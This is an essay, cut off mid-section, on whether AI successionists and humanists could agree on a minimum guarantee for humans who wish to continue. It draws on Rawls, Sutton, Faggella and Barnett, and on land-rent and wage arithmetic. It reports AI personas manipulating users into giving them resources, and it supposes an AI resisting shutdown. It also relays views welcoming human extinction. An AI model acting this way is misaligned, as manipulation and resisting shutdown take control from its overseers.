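# Non-coercion and the survival of humans who wish to continue, as common ground between successionists and humanists

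## The two camps and the proposed minimum

AI successionism is the view that artificial minds may, should or inevitably will take over from humanity, and that this can be a good outcome. Its opponents, the humanists, hold that humans should go on existing and directing their own future, whatever other minds come to exist. The two camps mostly argue about which beings ought to fill the world some centuries from now. They might still agree on the narrower question of what nobody may do to living people and their descendants in the meantime.

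One candidate for that smaller agreement is a minimum guarantee with three clauses: no violent death, no forced displacement, and protected continuation for humans who want it. Most people in either camp would probably accept the clause about violence. It is much less clear how many successionists would accept the other two, or how many humanists would think all three together are enough.

The dispute reached the newspapers through a falling-out between two technology billionaires. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Scott Alexander, 2024) repeats Business Insider's account of Elon Musk's 2015 birthday celebration, where Google cofounder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. His view may have changed since. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for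 a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk's remark as approval of replacing humans.

### Control and experiential successionism

The journalist Sigal Samuel defined successionists in Vox as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir, who think it wrong to suppress it or even to align it with human values, and who would hand the world over to it even if humans then went extinct. This definition combines the claim that AI should inherit the world with the claim that human extinction would be an acceptable result, and a person can hold either one without the other.

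Control successionism is the claim that humans should not steer the future. Its mildest form, which many humanists could accept, might have incorruptible AI systems run the parts of government that human bureaucracies run badly. Its strong form holds that humans should give up all choice and judgment about the fate of the world, and perhaps about their own lives, and leave these decisions to AI systems acting on their own volition.

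Experiential successionism concerns whose experiences give the world its value. Its adherents think that a universe with AIs but no people or animals could be as good as the present one or better.

A comfortable handover would satisfy the strong control successionist while leaving every human alive. In *Handing over humanity*, the biologist and writer Teslo (2026) describes an outlook that some in San Francisco call "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts its direction to AI. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that permanent disempowerment was not his preferred outcome, but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo reserves "successionism" for people who welcome human extinction. Under the wider definition, a handoverist who thinks the result is good is also a control successionist. Conversely, someone may believe that a civilisation of conscious AIs would be worth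 as much as ours and still want humans to decide whether it comes about.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026) argues that the label hides a larger group, who reject replacement by autonomous machines but want "posthumans" to take over. These posthumans would be people who have re-engineered their biology or uploaded their minds to computers. For the minimum guarantee, the successors' ancestry matters less than how they treat people who decline to join them, since a farmer who loses her land to an uploaded investor is no better off than one who loses it to an AI.

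Torres also distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which the new beings and ordinary humans live side by side, from a "replacement view". Torres thinks coexistence would not last, because humans would be useless to their successors and would keep consuming finite resources that the successors could use for other things. This prediction about the successors' motives is disputable, since many people today protect creatures they have no use for. But a guarantee of human survival would have to hold under the conditions Torres describes.

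Humanists also disagree among themselves. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous, but allows that a wiser future humanity might want some kind of handover. He rejects a handover now, against the wishes of most people, who want their children to inherit the future. Teslo likewise asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Both object partly to who decides, and the minimum does not address that objection, because people could be alive, at home and raising families under a government in which they have no say.

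### What each clause adds

Imagine a farming valley with four thousand inhabitants, and artificial minds that want the land for solar panels and server halls.

Suppose first that the machines kill everyone in the valley. The clause against violent death is meant to rule this out. The fear of such a death is also an old kind of common ground. Thomas Hobbes, writing during the religious and civil conflicts of the seventeenth century, appealed to the fear of death because he saw little else that his divided readers shared.

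Suppose vehicles collect the four thousand inhabitants without hurting anybody and take them to a city several hundred kilometres away, where they get good flats, a clinic and a monthly allowance. A ban on killing would permit this, but the clause against forced displacement forbids it because the inhabitants did not freely consent to losing their homes and land. This is true even though the flats are good and the inhabitants may well have children in the city.

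Or suppose nobody comes. The families keep the deeds to their farms, but the machines grow food more cheaply than the farmers can and outbid them for water, fuel and spare parts. Young couples cannot afford a child, the school closes, and about ninety years later the last inhabitant dies of old age. There was no violence and, on a narrow reading, no displacement. Only the clause on protected continuation covers this case, because it promises willing humans secure means to live, raise children and keep their communities going over generations.

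That promise requires more than the other two clauses, which the machines can keep simply by not killing or evicting anyone. Keeping the valley's school open requires someone to hold back land or income from a higher bidder for as long as people want to live there. This distinction is familiar in political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* records that Rawls, a leading liberal theorist, refused to count libertarianism as a liberal conception of justice, in part because libertarians do not assure all citizens sufficient means to use their freedoms. A strict libertarian in either camp could accept the bans on killing and eviction but refuse to pay to support anyone's grandchildren.

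The wording leaves much open. "Forced" clearly covers removal by soldiers. Whether it also covers prices depends on the theory of coercion, since some philosophers require a threat or a violated right and others only a lack of acceptable options. If prices can force people out, the valley's slow emptying also breaches the displacement clause, because the farmers lost their means of living. The guarantee also doesn't specify a number of humans or a standard of comfort. And the words "who want it" limit its protection to what people choose. A couple who would rather not have children, or who regard an AI as their heir, lose nothing it protects if the valley empties.

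### Why a ban on killing leaves peaceful replacement open

Alexander tells two stories about the future. In the pessimistic one, an AI with no consciousness and a single fixed goal, making paperclips, kills all humans and turns the galaxy into paperclips. In the optimistic one, AIs and humans live together peacefully for a while and some humans merge with machines. The AIs and cyborgs then colonise the galaxy, where they make art and argue about politics. The remaining humans stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they preferred sexbots to real relationships. He expects something between the two, and would call it catastrophic or basically fine depending on which features it took from each.

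Alexander then considers a harder case, in which an alien fleet, more advanced than humanity and presumably conscious, is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He asks whether humans should use some lucky trick to destroy it, and bets that even Larry Page would say yes. He argues that the basic rights of life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison of which species is superior. He adds that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not want to replace humans by force.

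A humanist and a successionist can agree about the fleet and still disagree as much as before about the humans who dwindled on Earth. Everyone now alive will be dead in about 125 years, with or without AI, so humanity would end if births simply stopped. An experiential successionist may see no victim and no loss in such an ending, provided the beings who remain have lives as good as ours, while a humanist sees the loss of everything that mattered. A rule against killing cannot settle this disagreement, because nobody in the story breaks it.

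Alexander's list goes beyond that rule. A right to property would stop the vehicles that emptied the valley, but it would not keep the school open, because a family can keep all its land and still be unable to afford a child.

Kulveit expects replacement to come mainly by force or trickery, because most people want their children to inherit the future. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, already persuaded users to give them resources and to campaign for AI rights, and he expects manipulation to get better. This is a problem for a guarantee that protects only people who want to continue. A sufficiently persuasive machine could talk people out of wanting to continue without breaching the guarantee, unless "want" means something stricter than what a person says after a long conversation with the machine. Still, prices alone emptied the valley, and a low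 price for grain is neither force nor trickery in the ordinary sense.

### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

If both camps accepted the three clauses, their reasons would matter. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with irreconcilable religions and philosophies could live stably under one constitution, and distinguished two kinds of agreement.

A modus vivendi works like a treaty between two states with opposed aims. The negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and make sure that both states know this. Each then complies out of national interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense, and may do so if circumstances change.

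In an overlapping consensus, each party accepts the same principles for moral reasons drawn from its own outlook. Rawls's model has three members: a religious believer whose faith teaches toleration, a liberal who follows Kant or Mill, and someone who finds the political values convincing without any deeper theory.

Rawls tells the two apart by asking what would happen if one party became dominant. In a consensus, that party would go on supporting the rules. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have failed this test, because both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Toleration between them could last only until one side was strong enough to do without it. But doctrines can change, and by 1965 the Catholic Church had found grounds for toleration in its own teaching. That year the Second Vatican Council, in a passage quoted by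 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, declared religious freedom a right founded on the dignity of the person, as known through revelation and reason.

Basu (2021), in *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational*, sets out to revise Rawls's assumption that self-interested reasoning cannot by itself motivate restraint or cooperation. If it can, a modus vivendi, or bargain, may be more stable than Rawls supposed.

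The test is whether each camp would keep to the minimum guarantee if it had the upper hand. This matters especially here because successionists predict a shift of power. Humans now control the land, the courts and the armies, and they would need the guarantee most after losing that control. A successionist who would spare the valley because its inhabitants can still switch the machines off is offering a modus vivendi, which would end once they no longer could. One who believes that nobody may drive out a person who wants to stay, however brilliant the newcomers, has a moral reason that would survive the shift. Humanists may pass the test even if they find the minimum meagre, because they can keep to its clauses while asking for more.

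Rawls doubted that utilitarians, who judge actions by total or average welfare, could belong to a consensus of this sort, because suppressing the liberties of a few might produce the greatest welfare. Experiential successionists who add up value in the same way face the same problem. If the valley would hold more happiness as server halls, their reasoning favours clearing it. Rawls hoped that utilitarians might come to support basic liberties indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare, and successionists could do the same.

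His idea does not fit this case perfectly. He was thinking of citizens in an established democracy who agree on a whole conception of justice, which is much more than the three clauses proposed here. The parties also differ, because successionists and humanists are both, for now, groups of humans, and a promise between them would not bind the artificial minds that later had to keep it. Either the builders of those minds would have to instil the same commitment in them, or some institution would have to enforce it.

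Rawls also warned that agreement on principles is worthless unless the parties agree on how to tell whether anyone has met them. Two people can both endorse "no forced displacement" and still disagree about whether it covers a farmer driven out by prices. The seven cases that follow include public statements, thought experiments, proposals and the eviction of Scottish Highlanders. Each is therefore examined using Rawls's test of whether it offers a consensus or a modus vivendi, and the same four questions. Does the protection cover everyone alive, only those who ask for it, or their descendants too? Does it protect them from killing, from eviction, or also from being priced out? Who gives up land and energy they would have used, so that it can be kept for humans? And who enforces the protection once humans can no longer do it themselves?

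## What Sutton, Faggella and Barnett concede to humans who want to continue

A successionist who says the farming valley will be left alone could have any of four reasons. She may hold a principle of consent, that nobody should have to give up a home or a way of life without agreeing to it. She may think land should go to whoever can do the most good with it, but add an outside constraint, a rule against violence or theft that does not follow from that theory. She may think the valley is so small that sparing it would barely affect her plans, and offer this as a compromise to the people who object to them. Or she may only be predicting that the farmers will be fine, without promising anything.

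All four reasons lead to the same result as long as land is plentiful. The results would differ if the machines had built on all the other land and wanted the valley too, so it matters which reason a given successionist has in mind.

### Sutton's four steps and his remark about consent

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He received the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In September 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him about AI succession. Sutton called it inevitable and gave an argument in four steps:

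1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around are bound to gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to AIs, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

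Sutton's four-step argument is about power. Even if every step is right, it does not follow that humans will die out or that the handover will be good, and Sutton himself said the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to influence which outcome we get.

Steps one and four are the easiest to doubt. On step one, humans have no world government, but states with opposed aims sometimes keep treaties, and a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems would need agreement only on that subject. On step four, the most intelligent people in a country seldom govern it. Sutton could reply that the differences among people are small, and that humans hold most of the good land on Earth because the gap between them and the other apes is large. That is a fair reply, but it suggests that people in the valley would keep only what AI left them, as gorillas keep only the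 forests that humans leave them.

Sutton welcomes the change for reasons separate from the four steps. He counts building intelligent machines as a success in humanity's effort, over thousands of years, to understand its own minds. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Living things reproduce, and parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, whereas AIs are designed and can design other AIs. Sutton ranks this shift among the great stages of the universe, along with the appearance of stars, planets and life. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship would not reassure him, because the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them.

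Near the end of the conversation, Patel compared AIs to children, whom parents can give good values without planning their careers, and suggested that AIs should at least be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, then conceded that perhaps we should also seek to make change "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

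This is a principle of consent that does not depend on humans being useful or needing few resources to sustain. Sutton mentioned it only briefly in a long conversation, and did not say whose consent he meant or what they would be consenting to.

The remark is hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable", because if AI will take over whatever people think, humanity as a whole cannot refuse. The principle makes more sense when applied to individuals. Nobody in the valley can stop the machines from existing or from growing richer than the farmers, but each farmer can still refuse to upload her mind or sell her land. On this reading, Sutton supports the clause against forced displacement but does not meet Kulveit's objection to any handover that most of humanity has not agreed to.

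Sutton gives less support to protected continuation. He told Patel that people have much more control over their own lives and families than over the universe, and that it is appropriate for them to pursue such local goals. A farmer who wants to raise children in the valley has a goal of this kind. But Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to always have things good because we were here first. If the farmers can no longer afford a child and ask somebody to reserve land for them, their request closely resembles that entitlement. If resources flow to the most intelligent, as step four of his argument holds, the farmers will probably end up in this position.

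It is also unclear who would enforce the principle. In a talk at the 2025 Upper Bound conference, reported in BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, Sutton said that the arguments for centralised control of AI and of people were eerily similar and came from fear. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted that humans are often bad at it. Sutton (2026) takes the same position in *The future of AI*. Such cooperation lasts only as long as both sides gain from it, which makes it a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. Once the valley produces nothing that the machines want to buy, mutual benefit gives them no reason to leave it alone, and Sutton would presumably oppose a central authority strong enough to make them do so.

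His other statements are less comforting. Critics quote him as saying, in an earlier talk on succession, that AIs might "displace us from existence". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a milder account of the talk in *Import AI 340* (2023). He found no claim that machines would kill us, and reported that Sutton expected us to be able to arrange a "comfortable retirement" for our species if we managed the transition carefully. The two accounts are compatible, since a species could retire in comfort and then cease to exist. But Sutton's prediction is conditional, and Clark's summary includes no claim that humans would be owed a retirement after a careless transition.

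The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton, at a University of Toronto session in 2023, proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI and warned against holding AI agents in an inferior status. His proposal is hard to reconcile with a rule of consent, because consent means little if people ought not to refuse. He may have meant only that people should not use force against AIs, which would still allow a farmer, for example, to refuse to sell.

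In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said that biological extinction was "not the point", because the light of human understanding could go on "without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited scientists, replied that Sutton and Larry Page wanted to play dice with humanity's future, and that this should be a crime. Later, the author David A. Price interviewed Sutton for a Wall Street Journal essay about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* repeats the phrase. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton's reply, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, began by saying that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA.

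Someone could say all this and still believe that nobody may force the change on living people. But if humanity is valuable for an understanding that machines could carry on, that value is no reason to ask the farmers' permission. Sutton's principle of consent has to rest on a separate belief about how to treat people, and he has not explained what it is.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposia on what he calls the "worthy successor". According to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he argues that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to build a mind with such power and wisdom that "you would gladly prefer" to have it, and not human beings, decide where life goes next. In his invitation to one gathering, he wrote that the event was about a "posthuman transition", not about an artificial general intelligence that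 would serve humanity forever as a tool.

The definition sets a standard that a successor has to meet, and an AI that cared only about making paperclips would fail it. Faggella clearly thinks that some successions would be bad. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on preferable and non-preferable futures, and Sutton was the guest in its second instalment. The journalist Robert Wright recorded a conversation with Faggella in January 2026. *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026) lists topics that include succession scenarios to avoid and whether AI will have any use for us.

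Faggella's definition guarantees nothing to the people who would live under the successor. Whether their consent matters depends on who "you" refers to. If it means every living person, a single person who did not gladly prefer the successor could hold up the handover, and Faggella would be committed to a stronger principle of consent than Sutton's. If it means a wise judge, or Faggella and his guests, other people's refusal would not count.

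Faggella's own argument points towards the wise judge. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a symposium he held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is. He compared consciousness to a flame, perhaps rarer and more valuable than anything else, and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI spread the flame much further, if it could do so and experience bliss beyond anything we can dream of.

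Someone who accepts this picture has a reason to spread the flame, but so far no reason to protect the old torch. Faggella might answer that an intelligence wise enough to be worthy would also be kind to people who want to stay as they are. That would be a prediction about the successor's character. If it proved wrong, the farmers would already have handed over control and would have no way to make the successor treat them kindly.

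### Successionists who concede nothing

Some of the people at the New York symposium went further than their host. Samuel could attend only if she named nobody but the keynote speakers, so she quotes the others anonymously. A researcher from a major AI company told her it was fine if humans did not survive at all, because AI systems had been trained on human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. This offers nothing to a person who wants to continue, since only what people wrote would last.

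A biologist at the same table wanted humans to merge with AI. He would ask AI to work out how, then let it control its own evolution and, with it, ours. He said only a select group of people would make it to the next stage. The minimum guarantee is mainly for everyone else, and Samuel's account of the biologist's plan includes no provision for them.

It is hard to tell how common such opinions are. Samuel considers them highly influential, and at the event she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. But not everyone who attended agreed with them. Former congressman Brad Carson, one of the speakers, argued that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

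The clearest refusal comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". In an essay quoted by Mind Matters (2026), another philosopher, Vincent Lê, writes that Land finds this prospect joyous and thinks humans can contribute only by getting out of the way. Science and Culture Today's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) also cites Lê, reporting that Land values capitalism as the system best able to cause human extinction and replace us with an artificial superintelligence. Both outlets are hostile to Land, but the summary comes from Lê, who is a scholar of his work. On this view, the farmers' wish to stay is an obstacle that the process will remove, and it doesn't matter whether it uses vehicles or prices.

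Other people may seem to belong in this group but don't. Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Samuel quotes his statement that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter to the movement whether a mind runs on cells or on silicon. A person can be neutral in this way and still oppose killing or evicting anyone. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* counts Page among those who would be glad to see intelligent machines replace humanity. The charge comes from an opponent and concerns the result Page would welcome, not what he would allow anyone to do to bring it about. Alexander could still be right in betting that Page would defend the Earth against a murderous alien fleet.

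### Barnett's peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett argues that sufficiently advanced AIs should have legal autonomy, meaning roughly the freedoms that adult humans have. He distinguishes violent from peaceful human disempowerment, and thinks that people who worry about AI risk are wrong to treat every kind as a disaster. In peaceful disempowerment, humanity's share of wealth, social power, prestige and decision-making falls, eventually perhaps to a very low level, much as the landed aristocracy's did after the Industrial Revolution. But humans and AIs continue to live together and cooperate, without major violence or catastrophe.

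Barnett would not call it peaceful if AIs later turned hostile and tried to annihilate humanity, or if they subverted law and politics so completely that humans lost all their rights. Nor would he call it peaceful if AIs heated the atmosphere until it killed every human, or if they stole all of humanity's wealth and left people dramatically poorer.

The atmosphere example goes beyond a ban on ordinary violence, because nobody has to intend the deaths. The machines might run so much industry that the air became too hot for humans to survive. By ruling this out, Barnett makes AIs responsible for the side effects of what they build, which matters a good deal to farmers who live next to data centers.

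Barnett's exclusion of theft is close to the clause against forced displacement. Vehicles that carried off the four thousand inhabitants would deprive them of land they own, and it would be odd to forbid the theft of all humanity's wealth but permit the theft of one valley. The definition does not cover AIs that buy the land at the market price, an objection Barnett answers elsewhere. It also allows humans to lose nearly all their influence, which would make it hard for them to insist on the exclusions later.

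Barnett's main moral argument is that we should not discriminate against sophisticated minds because of what they are made of. He supports it by imagining a genetically engineered person who is "aligned" in the sense that she is made to exist entirely to serve her parents. The law would protect her from abuse, but she would have no independent rights. If she developed a preference that conflicted with her duties, even a harmless one like wanting to collect paperclips, her parents could replace her or rewrite her mind. Most people would find this horrifying. Barnett thinks common plans for AI alignment are strikingly similar, and that the most obvious difference is that the servant is artificial.

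A humanist could accept much of this without giving up the minimum guarantee. A grown daughter has the right to run her own life, but that doesn't entitle her to her parents' house. Barnett also accepts limits on AIs' freedom. He thinks we should extend freedoms to them gradually, because we know so little about how they will behave, and that we may have to restrain those that do harm, as we restrain violent people.

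The source of Barnett's ban on killing and theft is less clear. He leans towards preference utilitarianism, which judges an outcome by how well it satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. If a billion AIs want the valley's electricity, and their preferences together outweigh the farmers' wish to stay, the better outcome under this theory is that the AIs get it. Using the vehicles is not wrong in itself. His exclusions therefore look like a constraint added from outside the theory. But he also says that the law should give AIs whatever combination of freedoms and limits maximises social welfare, counting humans and AIs together. In that case the farmers' property rights are only a means to the greatest total welfare, and a legislature of utilitarians would repeal them if another law produced more. Barnett expects the exclusions to be consistent with maximising welfare, and as long as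 they are, he does not have to choose between the two.

That expectation rests on two predictions. One is that individual humans can do well even as humanity's share declines, by upgrading or uploading their minds or by benefiting from the wealth AIs create. The other is that AIs with legal freedoms will have good reason to stay peaceful, since they can get what they want within the law, whereas AIs that humans treat as tools will have reason to rebel.

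A reader objected that AIs would be unlikely to earn more than a subsistence wage without legal intervention, and that humans start with all the wealth. If so, humans might keep their share for a long time. When the same reader asked how AIs with independent goals would arise, Barnett gave the example of an AI that serves a billionaire and, after he dies, keeps pursuing what it takes to be his wishes and resists being shut down. This AI might control a fortune without having stolen anything. It would not have consented to any guarantee, and whether it treated the valley well would depend on the law and on its own interests.

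### When keeping humans becomes costly

Suppose the machines at first give up a millionth of their output by leaving the valley alone. Then they discover that it holds the best deposit of a metal they need, and leaving it alone now means giving up a tenth of their output.

A comfortable retirement, the prosperity that Barnett expects and the kindness one might hope for from a worthy successor are all predictions. If the machines clear the valley, the predictions will have been wrong, but nobody will have broken a promise that the farmers could appeal to. The predictions may also have done some harm, because people who believed them had less reason to ask for a firm commitment while they still had the power to get one.

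A compromise that successors accept only because it requires few of their resources fails almost as easily, since they lose their reason to keep it if it comes to require many. None of the three men plainly offers such a compromise, although Sutton's "comfortable retirement" comes close if it means supporting humanity with resources the successors would hardly miss. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's proposal to reserve a small share of resources for humans is a better example. The parties could write such a compromise into a contract while it still required few resources, but the machines would need another reason to honour the contract once it required many.

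A constraint from outside the theory works better, at least in principle. If nobody may kill or rob the farmers, the value of the metal doesn't matter. But the rest of the theory still gives a reason to take it, and that reason gets stronger as the stakes rise. This would be a problem for anyone who, like Derek Shiller, argues for giving the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives. Many philosophers who believe in rights also think a right can be overridden when enough is at stake. Conflicts among humans rarely reach that point. But if a tenth of the machines' output could support billions of happy minds, a utilitarian with a rule against theft would be under pressure to make an exception almost at once. Barnett's exclusions are open to this pressure unless he is willing to say they hold even when they lower the total.

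Sutton's principle of consent holds up best, because consent matters most when somebody else badly wants what you have. Under it, a farmer may refuse any offer, however high. But governments make exceptions, such as compelling landowners to sell for railways and reservoirs in return for compensation. A successionist who accepted consent with the same exceptions could move everyone in the valley to good flats in the city and say he had treated them as well as any modern state would. To protect them when doing so means giving up a tenth, Sutton would have to mean something stricter than current law, and his wording was tentative.

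The principle also does little to stop the valley from slowly emptying if change counts as voluntary whenever nobody makes a threat or breaks a law. The machines could then get the metal by outbidding the farmers and waiting until each family chose to sell.

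## When AIs lawfully outbid humans for farmland

A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked Matthew Barnett about a case that falls between violent and peaceful disempowerment. In this case, a great many people become unable to provide for themselves over some months or years, although the AIs responsible have done nothing violent or illegal. In the commenter's example, AIs buy farmland and use it for something else, which one might call an indirect form of violence.

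Barnett answered that it would be bad if a large fraction of humans became destitute and died, and just as bad if other humans caused it. He thought the more important question was whether legal rights for AIs would make this likely, and he believed they would not. He expected automation to create so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy. People would live on interest, dividends, asset sales, welfare payments, charity and help from relatives. Some would still have jobs in which customers prefer a human, perhaps in childcare.

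This reply is an assessment of the outcome and leaves open whether the AIs would be wrong to buy the land. Barnett's definition of peaceful disempowerment rules out stealing humanity's wealth, but buying land at the asking price isn't theft. He doesn't need to settle the question if he is right about abundance.

The commenter was not reassured, and wrote that it would be a mistake to let more than 90% of people depend on welfare or charity while automated agents did the work that now supports them, because we lack the political wisdom to sustain such an arrangement. People have bargaining power today because companies need them. The commenter doubted that a rich automated economy would keep making things for humans who had lost that power, and thought that jobs in which customers prefer a human would be too few to matter.

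### A hectare at ten times the rent

Suppose a hectare of the farming valley grows enough food for five people and rents for $4,000 a year. AIs then offer $40,000 to use it for solar panels and server halls. The owner can lease to them, so anyone who wants to grow food there has to match their offer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rent of a hectare, per year | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Land cost of food for one person, per year | $800 | $8,000 |
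| Land cost of food for a household of three, per year | $2,400 | $24,000 |
| Income of that household, per year | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Price of a hectare, at a 5% discount rate | $80,000 | $800,000 |

The offer raises the cost of the land that feeds the household from a fifth of its income to twice its income, not counting seed or transport.

The offer ruins the tenant next door, who owns nothing, but it makes the owner of the hectare $720,000 richer. A buyer of land pays for the right to its future rents, and at a 5% discount rate that right is worth twenty times the annual rent. The owner also doesn't have to sell. A household that owns 0.6 hectares can feed three people from its own fields whatever happens to rents. Even 0.3 hectares would be just enough, because $12,000 in rent and $12,000 in earnings add up to $24,000.

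Some owners may also struggle to keep their land. If property tax is 1% of market value, the annual bill for a hectare rises from $800 to $8,000, even though the farmer grows no more than before.

A subsidy could cover the difference between what the inhabitants can pay and what the machines offer. Suppose the valley has 8,000 hectares, and its four thousand inhabitants need 800 of them to grow their food. A household of three that spent its whole income on land could pay $20,000 a hectare, so matching the machines' offer of $40,000 would take a subsidy of $20,000 a hectare, or $16 million a year in total. A tax of about 5.6% on the $288 million in rent from the other 7,200 hectares would fund it. But the household would have no money left for clothes or a doctor. Bringing its land cost back down to $2,400 would require a subsidy of $36,000 a hectare and a tax of 10%.

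The tax rate would barely rise if the machines bid more. Even at $4 million a hectare it would stay just under 11.1%, because replacing the lost rent on a tenth of the land can never take more than a ninth of the rent on the other nine tenths. The total cost of protecting the valley's food would still grow with the bids, though, and a utilitarian would count the happy minds that those 800 hectares could have powered.

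Nothing on this scale is happening now. Willison (2026) quotes Andy Masley, who makes fun of the alarm when a farmer in Loudoun County sells a few acres of mediocre hay field to a data-center company for ten times their agricultural value. By Masley's figures, farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024, 77 times all data-center land in 2028, and grew more food than ever on what was left. The tenfold offer in the example is therefore realistic, but such offers cover far too little land to affect the price of food. Server halls don't need fertile soil, so the machines could fill deserts or build at sea before they had any reason to bid for good fields. The example therefore describes a much later stage, if it ever comes.

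### Why wages may not keep up

The example holds the household's income at $12,000. Pay has risen as economies have grown richer over the last two centuries, but Barnett (2025) explains why that pattern could end in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including tasks that nobody has invented yet. He puts the chance that human wages will fall below the level needed to stay alive at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125.

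His argument uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which in this formula is a · Y / L. If an AGI can do any job, each copy counts as one more worker.

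Suppose AGIs multiply both labour and capital by a thousand while the amount of land stays the same, and c is 0.1. Output rises about 500-fold. But there are a thousand times as many workers, so the wage falls by half. The rent on land, which is c · Y / W, rises about 500-fold.

Better technology can make up for the lost half, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But it won't do much to help workers rent land, because in this formula an increase in A raises wages and rents in the same proportion. However large A becomes, a day's pay rents a thousandth of the land it used to. Workers could still eat if new methods grew the same food on far less land. These numbers depend on the formula's assumption that land always receives the same share of income.

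Technology cannot improve forever either. Barnett calculates that productivity growth of only 1% a year, kept up for 30,000 years, would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He concludes that innovation must eventually slow, and that scarce land and energy will then push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution.

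In those earlier centuries wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and employers had to pay the survivors more. AGIs remove this limit, since an employer can replace a starving worker with another machine. Wages can then fall to the cost of running the machine, which may be much less than a person needs to live. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly concludes that as computing power grows, wages converge on the value of the computing resources that the work would require. Restrepo allows that people may keep some work to themselves, but only work that is not essential to growth.

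The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz analyse the same problem in steps, beginning with machines that substitute perfectly for human workers. When the stock of capital is fixed, each extra machine lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose. If people can build factories as quickly as they build robots, wages need not fall, although the workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Workers become poorer in absolute terms once production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, and the landowners collect the gains. Workers can become poorer even if their wages still buy as many manufactured goods, because they also need somewhere to live.

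Korinek and Stiglitz think that human numbers would decline even without starvation if more and more people decided, given the prices they face, that they could not afford enough children to replace themselves. The valley emptied this way when young couples could not afford a child.

Critics of Barnett's essay ask why he treats AI as additional labour, when economists usually count machines as capital, and capital has raised wages. The power loom replaced weavers, but factories still needed workers, and new industries hired the people who had lost their jobs. Barnett answers that an AGI, as he defines it, could run the factory and also take the jobs in the new industries. His forecast therefore depends on machines being able to do everything, and on customers and lawmakers not insisting on humans. He acknowledges that either kind of insistence could keep wages up.

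Wages might also give little warning. Economists have modelled production as a chain of tasks that must all be done, with machines taking over more and more of them. In such a model, labour stays scarce and wages stay high until automation passes a threshold close to completion. Tenants who judged by their wages whether they needed a guarantee could ask for one too late.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

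Economists often reply that people will always have something to sell, however good the machines become. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can pick 100 crates of apples or write 100 letters, while a person can pick ten crates or write one letter. The AI gives up one letter for each crate it picks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a letter. Both can gain if the person picks apples and the AI writes letters.

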